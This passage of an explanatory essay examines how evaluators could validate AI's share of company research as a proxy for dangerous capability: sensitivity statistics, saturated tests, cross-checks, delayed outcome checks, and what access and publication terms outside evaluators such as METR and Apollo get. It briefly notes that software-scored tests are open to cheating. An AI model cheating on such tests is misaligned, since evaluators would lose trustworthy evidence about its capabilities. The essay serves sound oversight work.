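| Not flagged | 1 | 14 | 15 |
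| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The proxy catches three of the four dangerous models, a sensitivity of 75%. Three of its five flags are correct, or 60%. These results are respectable but unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 4 runs from about 19% to 99%, so the proxy might catch almost every dangerous model or only one in five.

Only the four dangerous models out of the twenty count towards sensitivity. Even if the proxy caught 30 of 40 dangerous models, the interval would run from about 59% to 87%. Real models also resemble each other, since a company usually builds each one using the methods and data behind the last. Four dangerous versions of Claude would therefore provide less information than four unrelated dangerous models.

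The share of correct flags also depends on how common dangerous models are. In the example, the proxy wrongly flags 2 of 16 harmless models, or 12.5%. If it had the same error rates on 100 models, 4 of them dangerous, it would catch 3 dangerous models and wrongly flag 12 harmless ones. Only 3 of its 15 flags, or 20%, would be right, compared with 60% in the example.

Graded results make better use of a small sample than yes-or-no results. If evaluators compared the size of AI's role with test scores across 20 unrelated models and found a correlation of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.46 to 0.90. That would be good evidence of a relationship, but it wouldn't show where to set the threshold between safe and dangerous, which depends on the few models near it.

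### When the direct tests are unreliable too

In practice, evaluators have to use direct tests to judge which models are over the threshold, and many of those tests have saturated. Suppose three successive models score 97%, 98% and 97% on a test while the share of a company's research they lead rises from 5% to 15% to 26%. Evaluators couldn't tell from the scores whether the models had become more capable or the company had come to trust them more.

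Using direct tests to check whether AI's role in research is a good measure is somewhat circular, since people turned to that measure partly because the tests had stopped distinguishing between the best models.

Errors in the tests can make a proxy look better or worse than it is. In the example above, suppose a fifth model is also dangerous but the tests miss it. If the proxy misses it too, evaluators will still calculate a sensitivity of 75%, but the true figure is 3 out of 5, or 60%. If the fifth model is one of the two that the proxy seemed to flag wrongly, evaluators will count a correct warning as a false alarm. The proxy's true sensitivity is then 80%, and 80% of its flags are correct.

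It is more worrying if tests and company records both miss the same model, because the results look reassuring. This is also quite likely, since both cover coding better than they cover choosing what to research, and so could overlook a model that is strong mainly at choosing.

Physicists once had a similar problem with thermometers, because they had no independent way to know the true temperature. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Air thermometers agreed much better than mercury thermometers did. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings, so they couldn't all be right, and he could reject them without having a perfect thermometer to check them against.

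Evaluators can do something similar, as long as their checks have different weaknesses. Tests scored by software are vulnerable to cheating, and tests marked by experts depend on the experts' opinions. If a model does well on both, a fault in either test is less likely to explain the result. Repeating one analysis in many ways offers less protection. Rodriguez notes that METR varied the statistical methods, benchmarks and models in its study of Anthropic, and almost every version showed progress about twice as fast. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one arbitrary choice, but all the versions relied on benchmark scores.

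Later outcomes can provide a check that doesn't saturate. Evaluators could record the experiments that a model proposes in March, and find out by September which of them improved the company's next model. For a fair test, the company would also have to try a small random sample of the proposals its researchers rejected, to learn whether the rejections were mistakes. Six months is a long time to wait for a warning, but the purpose would be to learn how far to trust the faster measures, and evaluators could apply what they learned to every later model.

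The best direct tests should count most, as long as models can still improve their scores on them. TasteVal, which measures how much computing power models need to match experts, is one candidate. It would also help if evaluators published when each test stopped distinguishing between models and excluded later scores when calculating how well a proxy works.

### What outside evaluators would need to see

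All these designs depend on information that AI companies hold. In February, Anthropic's assessment of automated research relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't inspect, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR saw some of this material only because it was working with Anthropic on other projects.

To check whether role tracks capability, an outside team would need at least:

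- every important model, including unreleased ones, with the date when staff first got it and the freedom to run secret tests on it
- a random sample of work records that the evaluators draw themselves
- a history of the rules on who could use which model, and of how much computing power agents had
- all the test results, including failures and abandoned tests, with the amount spent on each attempt
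- private conversations with researchers, to learn about work that leaves no record

The history of access rules may be the easiest item to overlook. Without it, evaluators can't tell whether a model failed to help or nobody was allowed to use it.

Evaluators' access has improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its employees, and that it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and must be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they assess.

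In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see partly trained models, source code, training data and test data. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they won't test whether AI's role in research is a good guide to its dangerous capabilities.

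The terms of publication matter as much as access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That could seriously limit checks of AI's role, since some of the best evidence about who made a decision comes from the people who were there.

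Readers can see only part of the evidence from METR's study of Anthropic. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the published scores fit an acceleration of about 1.4 if Claude Mythos Preview's unusually large training run produced a one-time jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic removed. Rodriguez reports both views. Outsiders can check Ord's calculation, but they would need the removed evidence to check Shlegeris's reply. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

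A validation study might need less secrecy than a study of what is driving research. A company could publish the kappa between its own ratings and an outsider's, or the correlation between AI's role and test scores, without disclosing any research methods. It could also let a second outside team repeat the analysis on the same confidential data and publish only whether the team got the same result.
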